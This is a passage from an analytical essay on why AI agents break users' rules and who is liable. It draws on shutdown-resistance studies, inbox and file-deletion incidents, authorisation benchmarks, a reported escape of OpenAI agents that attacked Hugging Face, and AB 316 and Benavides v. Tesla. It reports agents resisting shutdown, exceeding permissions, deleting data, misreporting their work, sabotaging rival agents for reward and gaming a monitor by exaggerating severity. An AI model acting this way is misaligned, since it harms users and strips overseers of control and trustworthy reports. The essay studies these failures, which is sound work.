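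*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), a larger study of thirteen models, found that some resisted shutdown even when explicitly told not to. So although missing priorities explain the Google DeepMind results well, they may not explain every model's behaviour.

The model's behaviour in the 16% of runs comes close to insubordination. The instruction was in force, the model had read it and could have followed it, and its reasoning often mentioned the shutdown. The main argument against calling this insubordination is that the same user had also told the model to finish the task.

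### What an apology is worth

After Yue stopped her agent, it admitted violating her instruction, told her she was right to be upset, and promised that it would not happen again. This apparent confession would seem to settle whether the agent knew the rule.

But a language model writes an apology from the text in front of it. By then, that text presumably included Yue's complaint, and so included the rule again. "I violated it" can be accurate even if the rule was missing from the text when the agent deleted the mail. The model has no memory of its earlier reasons beyond what the conversation or its files contain.

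An apology is also likely whatever the cause. Suppose that an agent apologises 95% of the time after losing an instruction, and 90% of the time after knowingly breaking one. If the two explanations were equally probable beforehand, an apology raises the probability of a lost instruction to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

An investigator has learned almost nothing about the cause.

The coding agent's message that it had broken something was more useful, because the developer could check the reported damage against the log. An explanation drawn from records can also be useful. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. The user gave the log to Claude, which found a deletion command that listed three project folders and then the symbol for the home directory (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anyone can read the command and confirm that it would erase the home directory.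 Claude also said that the agent had included the symbol "accidentally", but this was a guess, although a reasonable one.

### What logs, reruns and changed instructions can show

For Yue's inbox, the most useful record would be the summary that OpenClaw wrote during compaction, which the software saves. Her explanation, that compaction removed the approval rule, is wrong if the summary contains the rule and much stronger if it doesn't.

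An investigator could then repeat the task on a copy of the inbox, say 50 times with the summary unchanged and 50 times with the missing sentence restored. If the agent deleted mail without approval in 40 of the first 50 runs and one of the second 50, the sentence's absence would be enough to explain the deletion. A single rerun would show little, since a model's errors can vary from one attempt to the next.

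The same approach works for the other explanations:

| Possible cause | What to look for in the records | What to change in a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction dropped the rule | a saved summary without the rule | restore the rule |
| The stop order arrived too late | the time at which the model received each message | deliver the order between two actions |
| The agent had a false picture of the disk | no check for links before the deletion | tell the agent which folders are links |
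| Two orders conflicted | reasoning that weighs one against the other | state which has priority |
| The agent knew the rule and broke it | reasoning that recognises the rule before the act | restate the rule, and see whether the agent still breaks it |

Reruns have limits because the company may have changed the model since the incident, and the agent may mistake a copied inbox for a test. A changed instruction can also work for the wrong reason, as the extra line about requesting problems may have done in the shutdown experiment. The reasoning an agent writes before it acts can be incomplete, but it is better evidence of why the agent broke a rule than an apology written afterward.

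In a 2026 incident that Großmann cites from an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, agents recognised in their recorded reasoning that an action was outside the intended scope, then took it anyway. This is the strongest evidence against innocent explanations, because neither a lost instruction nor a false picture of the environment accounts for it. Recognising what someone intended is slightly different from having an explicit order, but a reminder would only have repeated what the agents had already written down.

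### Matching the repair to the cause

Because compaction can drop a rule, VelvetShark recommends putting lasting rules in files that survive it. OpenClaw also reminds the agent to save important notes before compacting, but this relies on the agent recognising which notes are important. After the incident, Yue's agent wrote her approval rule into its memory as a "hard rule". That was probably the most valuable part of its apology, because the file would still be there in the next long session.

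An agent can read a saved rule and still act against it. VelvetShark itself warns that "prompts aren't enforcement", and that real safety requires permission gates and restrictions on tools. Yue's authorisation scope (the set of actions a user has allowed) covered reading mail and making suggestions, but the agent was technically able to delete mail as well. With read-only access, it could not have deleted anything, whether it had lost the rule, missed her messages or defied them. Like run-time assurance in aircraft, read-only access protects people before anyone has worked out the cause of a failure.

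Permissions are harder to set for an agent that has to delete things. If the coding agent had been allowed to delete only paths that began with the name of the test copy, that rule would still have allowed it to delete all 48,218 live files, because the script reached them through junctions (links to other folders) inside the copy. The permission check has to follow each junction and compare the real destination with the permitted folder. Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts which files its commands can reach, but Antipov notes that the built-in version does not work on Windows without WSL2, an added Linux environment.

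Backups limit data loss from any cause, but only if the agent cannot reach them. They also cannot undo actions such as sending an email. The project's Git history was in the same folder tree as the files, so the script destroyed both. Other developers on Reddit criticised the lack of a remote copy, which was partly fair. But a company that sells a coding agent can expect some customers to have only one copy of their work, just as Uber could expect some operators to look at their phones.

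A stop control should work outside the conversation, so that it doesn't depend on the model following a message. Yue had such a control on the computer, but she was holding her phone. A button on the phone that ended the process would have saved her the run to the computer. It would have helped the developer much less, because the script deleted about 540 files a second, and someone who took ten seconds to react would already have lost thousands.

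An action that fast has to be checked before it starts. The software could list the files a script is about to delete, show where they really are, and ask the user to approve the deletion. A notice that 48,218 of 55,550 files lay outside the test copy would have been hard to miss. Such requests should be rare, though, because a user who has to approve every small step will soon approve without reading, much as Uber's operators stopped watching a car that seldom failed.

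Stating priorities explicitly is the easiest fix, and the shutdown tests suggest it can work very well when two orders conflict. A user can say in one line that an order to stop outranks the task, and that waiting for approval outranks finishing. This would not have helped the coding agent, which did not identify any conflict between its orders. An agent like Yue's would also need the line in a file, since compaction could remove it from the chat, as it did the rule about waiting.

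## How often agents exceed what users allowed, and what the counts can show

A single incident, such as a deleted inbox, can show why one agent broke a rule, but not how common such failures are. Two large studies from 2026 provide counts. In one, agents went beyond what the user had allowed in about a fifth of test runs. In the other, violated constraints were developers' most common complaint about their coding agents. Both studies count boundary crossings, which don't measure insubordination because an agent can cross a boundary without realizing it exists.

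### A benchmark of authorisation

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, introduced a test called AuthorizationBench. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its user's instruction, and described each as an "authorisation contract" with three parts:

(*I*, *C*, *O*).

In the contract, *I* is the user's instruction, *C* is the set of criteria for completing the task, and *O* is the set of actions outside the authorisation. Suppose a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent completes the task if it reports the right fix, and it oversteps if it posts on the forum from the user's account. A language model judges completion and overstepping separately, so a run can succeed and still overstep. Unlike an assume-guarantee contract, this contract has no assumptions about the environment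 that could excuse the agent if they failed.

Zhang and colleagues varied the setting, stakes and pressures in these cases to produce 286 tasks, in areas from travel to healthcare. They ran every task with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent). This made 286 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 6,864 runs.

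The test environment never blocked the forbidden action, but the agent could always finish the task without it. A simulated user answered questions but did not watch the agent work. The agents could therefore have complied, which is one of the conditions for insubordination.

Each task also put pressure on the agent. Several pressures resemble the causes of the deleted mail and the shutdown results. For example, an early detail about the limits is buried under a mass of material, or two goals conflict with no ranking between them. In 118 tasks the pressure was malicious, such as a forged approval.

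Agents exceeded what users allowed in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Among runs that completed the task, the rate was nearly the same as the overall rate, at 19.1%.

Zhang and colleagues read too much into the overall rate when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. They built the tasks from known failures and added pressure to each, so agents probably overstep less often on ordinary tasks. But the benchmark detects only the actions listed for each task, so it may have missed other oversteps. The comparisons between conditions are more informative than the overall rate.

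### Reasoning, stakes and pressure

| Comparison | Overstep rates | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% | 0.77 |
| Overstep does direct harm, or does not (91 pairs of tasks) | 17.9% and 20.8% | 0.12 |
| Malicious or benign pressure (87 pairs of tasks) | 17.6% and 23.5% | 0.002 |

More reasoning made almost no difference to the overall rate. For individual model and harness combinations, the rate moved by up to six percentage points in either direction, but no change was statistically significant after correction. More reasoning may not help because an agent can't work out a limit that nobody has given it.

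The comparison of harmful and harmless oversteps used pairs of tasks that differed in their stakes. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash overstepped significantly less often when the action would do harm. Tasks without direct harm accounted for 36.6% of all oversteps, and a safety test that checks only for damage would miss those oversteps.

The last result, that an attacker's instructions were no more dangerous than everyday inconvenience, is more surprising. A planted document that orders an agent to leak a file may look suspicious, and developers train models to resist such attacks, whereas a shortcut that saves three steps looks like a helpful way to do the task.

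### Complaints in real coding sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real coding-agent sessions from 1,639 software projects, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. They counted a breakdown only if the developer corrected the agent or objected in the conversation. A language model extracted 29,896 candidate breakdowns, and a second pass discarded those the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

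A breakdown could have more than one label, so the shares below overlap.

| What went wrong | Share of breakdowns | A cause often assigned |
|---|---|---|
| The agent violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% | failure to follow a clearly received instruction (73.68%) |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | underspecified instruction (44.10%) |
| It misreported its own work | 22.58% | impossible to determine (48.17%) |
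| It wrote faulty code | 17.82% | impossible to determine (49.50%) |
| It went beyond the request | 10.20% | expanding the scope of the task (66.99%) |

Tang and colleagues define failure to follow "a clearly received instruction" as a residual category, for cases that the other causes do not explain. The category largely restates the complaint, and the cases in it may not be insubordination, despite the wording. The log shows that the instruction was in the conversation and that the agent did something else, which is true whether the agent overlooked the instruction or defied it.

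Some constraints were also less explicit than the label suggests. In one of the study's examples, an agent changed a cloud configuration and destroyed a developer's user data, then proposed changes that would have deleted the data store again. The case counts as a violated constraint, although according to its description the agent should have *inferred* the constraint once the loss was visible.

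People who read these logs also agree less often on why something went wrong than on what went wrong. Two researchers independently labelled 100 breakdowns and chose the same description of what went wrong in 79% of cases, but the same cause in only 65%. The language model that labelled the full set matched their final answers 84% of the time on what went wrong and 72% on causes. The model labelled the cause as impossible to determine from the log in 26.85% of all breakdowns. An investigator has to know the cause of a breakdown to classify it as insubordination, and the cause is the less reliable label.

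The number of breakdowns per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while constraint violations made up a growing share of them. Violations can become less frequent even as their share grows, so this trend does not show that agents violated constraints more often. For example, if breakdowns fall from 100 to 60 per thousand messages and the share that are constraint violations rises from 30% to 45%, violations fall from 30 to 27 per thousand messages. The share may have grown only because agents' coding improved faster than their ability to follow rules.

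Some of the overall fall may also reflect a change in tools. Command-line agents, which became more common in the later data, had 0.051 breakdowns per message, compared with 0.132 for agents built into code editors. The change in tools is less likely to explain the growing share of constraint violations, because that share grew in both groups.

Most breakdowns only wasted developers' time and reduced their trust. Tang and colleagues found 11 that did damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those an agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority. But developers were there to catch mistakes, and among breakdowns with a resolution recorded in the log, 91.49% needed a correction from the developer. The study also misses mistakes that developers silently fixed or never noticed.

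### Stating the limit

Rerunning a task with and without the rule could help to explain Yue's deleted inbox, and the same method works on a benchmark. Qu (2026) did something close to this with Claude Code in *Overeager Coding Agents*. The agent overstepped in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, and in 17.1% when Qu removed that statement.

Qu considers this a problem with benchmarks, because an agent that reads its limits in the prompt no longer has to infer them. The result is also good news for users, since one explicit statement prevented every overstep in those scenarios.

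AuthorizationBench mostly tests unstated limits. When Zhang and colleagues built the tasks, they used a reviewing model to check that nothing the agent could see revealed the limit. Their 19.2% figure therefore mainly measures how often agents fail to infer what a user would not want, which is a serious failing in an assistant but not disobedience.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) comes closer to testing defiance. Lim and Neo cut off real coding sessions partway and had another model play the user from that point. In one scenario, the agent needed to edit a file that turned out to be read-only, and it could override the protection. When the researchers added an explicit prohibition to CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped overriding the protection entirely, but Kimi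 K3 continued. Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, had reported that the model was excessively proactive.

Let *p*₀ be the overstep rate without the rule and *p*₁ the rate with it. The difference *p*₀ − *p*₁ estimates how much of the overstepping came from leaving the rule unstated. The remainder, *p*₁, is an upper limit on the rate of defiance, because an agent can also overlook a standing instruction or fail to see that it applies. For two of the three models, *p*₁ was zero. The third, Kimi K3, still overstepped with the rule, and may have been insubordinate if it recognised the prohibition before it acted.

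### How the menu changes what agents do

Sometimes an agent has a written assignment and oversteps anyway. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, put pairs of agents on a shared system for testing and releasing software. Each had a written record of which release was its own, but the system also permitted it to cancel the other agent's jobs. Kanchi defines a violation as an action that changes something and lies in

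*P* \ *D*,

where *P* is the set of actions the system permits and *D* is the set the agent's instructions assign to it. In other words, the agent was able to do it but had no authority to.

Kanchi varied whether the agent's list of options included actions against the other release, whether the list stated their effect, and whether the agents were competing. In the competitive version, an agent with score *S*₁ received a reward of

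50 + (*S*₁ − *S*₂)/2,

where *S*₂ was the other agent's score. An agent losing 0 to 100 received nothing, but it could raise its reward to 50 by wrecking the other release. The table gives the number of runs, out of 52, in which an agent crossed into the other's work.

| Conditions | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action not listed (all four versions) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
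| Listed, no competition, effect not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed, no competition, effect stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Listed, competition, effect not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Listed, competition, effect stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

In every condition, the agents had the tool to cancel the other's jobs, but none used it unless that action appeared on the list. A developer could therefore raise or lower the count of violations by changing the list, without changing the model, its permissions or its assignment, so the rate is hard to treat as a measure of how rebellious a model is.

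The crossings were often calculated. In 88% of them, the agent's reasoning mentioned the reward formula or its standing against the other agent. This shows that the agents were paying attention to the reward, but they may not have recognized that they were breaking a rule. An assignment is also weaker than a prohibition, and the reward made each agent's failure valuable to the other. Much of the blame belongs to the people who would write such an objective.

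Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, stayed within their assignments in all 100 runs. When they explained why, they mentioned harm or fairness about 88% of the time and ownership or scope only about 28%. A model that stays within its assignment to avoid hurting someone may exceed it when doing so looks harmless. Some conditions had as few as ten runs, and zero violations in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. Opus 5.5 also showed some awareness that it was being tested.

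Kanchi then added a monitor to block any action on the other agent's work, and it stopped every attempt. In a second environment, agents handled security incidents. For the two models affected, the monitor reduced the other agent's missed deadlines from 15 and 14 in 40 runs to none. But agents could still exaggerate the severity of their own incident to move it up the queue, because the monitor didn't block actions on an agent's own work.

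### Asking too seldom and asking too often

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of 23 failures derived from 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. Two of them concern when an agent should check with the user. "Under-escalation", taking a consequential step without asking, accounted for 4.2% of the failures that users described. "Over-escalation", asking when the agent should have continued, accounted for 1.2%.

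Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who gave over-escalation a severity score of 1.93 on a five-point scale, among the lowest of all the failures. They considered under-escalation severe and hard to notice. This makes sense because users see a needless question at once, but may not learn that the agent failed to ask one until after the damage is done.

The Reddit counts are a poor guide to how often each failure happens, because their ranking had practically no correlation with the share of surveyed users who had experienced each failure. Failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31.43% of the Reddit reports to 20.65% between January 2025 and June 2026, while constraint violations made up a growing share of the breakdowns that Tang and colleagues found in coding sessions. These trends can both be true because the Reddit complaints also cover problems such as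 cost and endless loops, which made up more of the total over time.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, built another taxonomy from 695 publicly reported incidents. The most common of its 12 failure types, found in 261 incidents, was "boundary violation", in which an agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. They based their categories on observable evidence rather than inferred intentions, and they warn that the counts show what people reported, not how common each failure is.

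### When an agent should stop and ask

Agents can ask the user as a fallback, and in AuthorizationBench they consulted the simulated user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area.

This correlation doesn't show that asking prevented the oversteps. Agents may ask mostly when a boundary is easy to see, in which case they might have respected it without asking. The simulated user was also unusually helpful. It replied every time the agent contacted it, however often that was, and had instructions to refuse every forbidden action the agent proposed. A better test would randomly require agents to ask in half the runs of each task.

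Other evidence on whether asking before continuing reduces overstepping is mixed. Qu found that OpenHands, a harness that does ask, had overstep rates of 0.2% to 4.5%, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for three more permissive products. That restraint did not carry over to AuthorizationBench, where all three harnesses tested, including OpenHands, averaged between 18.1% and 19.7%.

Agents also often ask unnecessary questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, recorded 609 questions, of which 53% were about something the user had already said and only 24% were about something the user had left out. Users can also give wrong answers. In one task, an agent asked which year was meant, and all four simulated users named 2025 or 2026. The website only had data for 2024, and all four runs failed.

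Whether a question is worth asking depends on what it could prevent. Let *p* be the probability that an action exceeds what the user allowed, *L* the cost to the user if it does, *a* the probability that the user would then refuse when asked, and *c* the cost of the interruption. The agent should ask if

*p* × *a* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an interruption takes one minute of the user's time, and users who are asked refuse 60% of the actions they don't want. If permanently deleting some files would destroy 500 minutes of work, the agent should ask whenever *p*, the probability that the user doesn't want the action, is above 1/(0.6 × 500), or about 0.3%. If the agent is about to archive some email, which the user could undo in two minutes, it should ask only if *p* is above about 83%.

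This agrees with *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), which compares the value of asking with the value of acting and accepting a correction. When users can correct the result afterwards, asking first often adds nothing. But users can only correct what they notice, so an agent that acts first needs to report plainly what it did.

According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a question about the goal loses nearly all its value once the agent has done 10% of the work, while a question about inputs stays useful until about halfway. If an agent builds the tables before asking whether "quarterly" means fiscal or calendar quarters, it has asked too late. None of the models tested asked at the best time. Some asked too often, in up to 52% of sessions, and others never asked.

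An agent doesn't have to stop work while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that asks early, carries on with the parts that don't depend on the answer, and withdraws the question if it finds the answer itself. But having other work to do can lead an agent to ask sooner, which puts more demand on the human. Someone who supervises many such agents could face the same kind of queue as Waymo's remote staff did during the power cut.

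These rules work for missing information but are weaker for missing permission, because they rely on the agent's own estimate of *p*. An agent that doesn't suspect a limit will estimate *p* as close to zero and go ahead. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) avoids this by using a policy tied to particular tools to decide which actions need approval. The agent must stop at an "authority gap", where the next step would have a major effect and the user has not clearly approved it. Its request for approval should name the specific action and key details, so that the user is not just clicking through a vague warning.

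Users may approve an action that exceeds the task even when they are asked first. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the tasks they had given it. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these overreaching actions, and people who had a model screen the actions first allowed 46%. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The 67% is not exactly comparable with the other two figures, because this group saw only the actions its rules sent back to it.

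It is unclear how many of these approvals were mistakes. Someone who agrees to let the agent call the airport has authorised the call, even if it wasn't part of the original task, and at least 84% of those asked in each group agreed. But some of the people who let the agent read their private messages probably hadn't thought about it. Careful and careless approvals look the same in a log, and both authorise the action.

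## Who answers when a system acted on its own: California's statute and other liability rules

Since January 1, 2026, California has barred companies from defending a civil case by arguing that their AI system caused the harm on its own. A company can still call its agent disobedient, but this doesn't shift responsibility away from the people who made or used it, and it may help the other side. Product law in the European Union and traffic law in Britain lead to much the same result.

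### The defence California barred

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing as a defense "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". It defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, which is broad enough to cover both robotaxis and agents that delete email.

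The statute also covers a broad range of defendants. If Summer Yue's agent had deleted someone else's only copy of a contract, it would cover the company that trained the model, the developers of OpenClaw and Yue herself. It is less clear whether the statute covers a company that merely hosts someone else's model, because hosting arguably fits none of those three roles. The law professor Anat Lior argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that hosts may deserve a share of liability when their choices contribute to harm.

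California passed its statute before anyone had successfully used the defence that a system acted on its own. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes one failed attempt in Canada. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued before a tribunal that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay Moffatt $812.02.

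The bill's supporters didn't want to wait for more such cases. According to the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), one pointed out that courts took 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability laws as a corner shop.

### What a defendant can still argue

AB 316 leaves every other defence in place. A defendant can present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of other people or companies. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records that legislators spelled this out in September 2025. TechNet, which represents technology executives, and the California Chamber of Commerce had warned that courts might otherwise exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved.

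TechNet also feared that the bill would create strict liability, under which a defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) answers that the bill doesn't change the basis for liability. The committee is right, since a plaintiff who sues for negligence must still prove negligence.

The California Assembly illustrates this with an imaginary company, XYZ, that sells navigation software for autonomous vehicles. To save money, XYZ skips recommended safety protocols and doesn't test the software adequately in construction zones. A car then meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping, and severely injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian has to show four things:

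1. XYZ owed the public a duty of care.
2. It breached that duty by releasing the software without proper tests.
3. The breach was a substantial factor in causing the injury, and the harm was foreseeable.
4. The pedestrian suffered a loss that the law compensates.

XYZ can argue that the carmaker shares the fault because it left out a manual override, but it can't argue that the software's "decision" to accelerate was an independent cause for which XYZ isn't responsible.

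This line will be hard to draw when the argument is about foreseeability. Suppose a developer tested a coding agent on 10,000 tasks and never saw it delete a file outside its folder. The developer may use that record to argue that it could not have foreseen a later deletion. It cannot argue that the agent learned the behavior by itself and that the developer therefore didn't cause the harm. The same test results could support both arguments, so a judge would have to decide which one the developer is making to the jury.

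The legislative record is of little help in interpreting the statute. In its analysis of the final bill, the Assembly wrote that the bill seeks to rule out the argument that an AI system acted unforeseeably, but the final text explicitly preserves evidence about foreseeability. The privacy committee had already quoted the Assembly's sentence in May, so it predates the September amendment, and the final text should prevail.

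No published court decision seems to have applied AB 316 yet. This isn't surprising, because the statute creates no new ground for suing and matters only when a defendant tries the argument it bars. Defendants can also make other arguments. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's outputs are not suitable targets for product liability claims. The University of San Diego, whose Children's Advocacy Institute sponsored the bill, told the governor that the bill merely clarified what even its opponents agreed the law should be. If so, its main effect may be to save plaintiffs from litigating the point.

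### Why calling the system disobedient doesn't help

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over an attack by the company's agents. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) describes the suit as being about AI models "going rogue", a description the state rejects. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of agents running on experimental models got out of OpenAI's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

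The state relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, and it doesn't need to show what the agents understood. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is true, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the next escape was unforeseeable. More generally, Monroy argues in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards.

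If investigators proved insubordination, a court would still examine what people knew and did, including whether the developer had seen such behaviour before and why the agent had access to the tools it used. A developer that blames the agent for disobeying an instruction admits that the instruction was not an adequate safeguard.

The cause of a failure can still affect how a court divides fault between people. If a user gave a clear order and the model broke it, that strengthens the user's case against the developer. If a summariser dropped the order, more of the fault lies with whoever designed the summariser. A user who gave two conflicting orders would have a weaker case. AB 316 allows all this evidence, so the logs and reruns that help engineers choose a repair are also useful in court.

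Axios describes an Australian case in which a user wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took away another customer's place. If this had happened in California, neither the user nor the developer could blame the agent. The user could argue that nobody expects such a request to lead to hacking. The developer would have a harder time arguing this, because AI companies know that their models can hack.

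The person who lost the place would still have to show that somebody was careless. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Ramakrishnan, of Yale Law School, defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, partly because it takes account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others.

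Negligence is harder to prove when nobody can explain a model's behaviour, but Lior says courts don't always need to examine how the model works. If an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone.

### The employee who disobeys

In general, an employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer had forbidden it. In the classic English case, *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled his horse-drawn bus across the road to block a rival's, although the company had given its drivers written instructions not to race or obstruct other buses. The company was liable because driving a bus was the job it employed him to do, even though he did it in a forbidden way.

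The reasons for this rule apply well to AI agents. An employer chooses its workers, profits from their work, and can insure against their mistakes more easily than a stranger can. If a company's agent deletes a customer's mail while sorting it, the deletion is as closely connected to the agent's job as the bus driver's manoeuvre was to his. Even proven disobedience by a human worker, who can explain what he understood, doesn't excuse the employer.

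The analogy fails in at least three places.

- **The employee's own wrong.** An employer is liable under this rule because an employee, who owed a duty of care, committed a wrong. An AI system has no legal duties to breach. The Assembly privacy committee puts it bluntly: AI systems "are not responsible actors".
- **The frolic.** An employer generally isn't liable if the employee has left the job behind for what an English judge in 1834 called a "frolic of his own". Victims can still sue the employee. If courts applied this exception to an agent that abandoned its task to mine cryptocurrency, there would be nobody left to sue, and the defence that California barred would be back under another name.
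- **The number of employers.** A bus driver usually has one employer. An agent may have a model developer, a company that built the software around the model, and a user, each of whom controls part of what it does.

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a proposal on an online forum, avoids the first two problems. Anyone who deployed an AI model would be liable for its actions as if they had acted themselves. Where liability depends on intent, a court would consider whether the AI had intent, even if nobody at the company did. Evidence of insubordination would then count heavily against the company. But courts would have to determine what a model intended, which engineers with full access to its logs often can't do.

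### Benavides v. Tesla

Before AB 316, a Florida crash had already tested how far a maker can rely on the limits it set for its own system. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

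Autopilot was a driver-assistance system, so McGee was supposed to supervise it. Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to use the steering function only on highways and other limited-access roads. The road in Key Largo was outside those limits because it led to a junction with a stop sign and a red light, but the software still let McGee use Autopilot there.

On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a bystander's death, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). The law firm WSHB calls it the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. Tesla has to pay $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. If the $43 million is Tesla's 33% share, the victims' total loss would be about $130 million.

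Tesla's lawyers argued that the plaintiffs were blaming the car although the driver, McGee, had "admitted and accepted responsibility" from the first day (Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*). They also argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. The jury evidently gave these points considerable weight, since it placed most of the fault on him.

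In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and said that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla's appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Several groups filed briefs on Tesla's side on July 9, 2026:

- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups argue that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt features that are not standard in cars.
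- In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the foundation argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish, and stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible.
- The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages.

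If the court applied that limit to the $43 million, punitive damages would fall to $129 million and Tesla's total to $172 million. If it used the full $130 million, the limit would be $390 million and the award would stand.

The foundation's point about the driver is weaker than it sounds, because punitive damages depend on how bad the defendant's own conduct was, and a company can behave very badly while causing only a third of the harm. Whether Tesla's conduct was that bad is a separate question, and it is fair to ask the appeals court to consider it.

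### Can a declared domain serve as an excuse?

A maker defines the operating domain of its own product. If users were responsible for everything outside that domain, the maker could declare a narrow one, sell the product to people who will obviously use it more widely, and deny responsibility for the results. This is the main reason to distrust the category of out-of-domain behaviour, and Benavides is a good test of it.

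The verdict suggests that declaring where a system is meant to be used doesn't protect its maker from liability for other uses that it could foresee and prevent. Tesla had reason to foresee this use because in 2017, after an earlier fatal crash involving Autopilot, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and other carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. A car with a map and a satellite receiver can usually detect whether it is on a highway, and Uber's test software would not switch on away from a mapped route.

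Tesla had also given drivers a different impression of what the system could do. In a 2016 video, the company showed a car driving itself and told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that the footage was later revealed to be staged. Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, considers the size of the award less important than the chance for jurors to compare this kind of marketing with internal Tesla evidence.

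Tesla's defenders reply that drivers had received warnings and kept control of the car throughout. That supports blaming McGee, and the jury accepted much of the argument, but it's a poor reason to deny compensation to the victims, who were standing beside a parked car and hadn't agreed to anything. Warnings also rely on the driver's attention, which tends to fade as automation improves. The Tempe case showed how easily the person behind the wheel can be blamed for everyone's decisions, whereas the jury in Benavides divided the blame.

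The Chamber's argument deserves more weight. A court that demands safeguards no other carmaker has fitted is using hindsight and could discourage companies from offering useful features. But US courts have long treated an industry's usual practice as evidence, but not proof, of reasonable care, since a whole industry can be careless.

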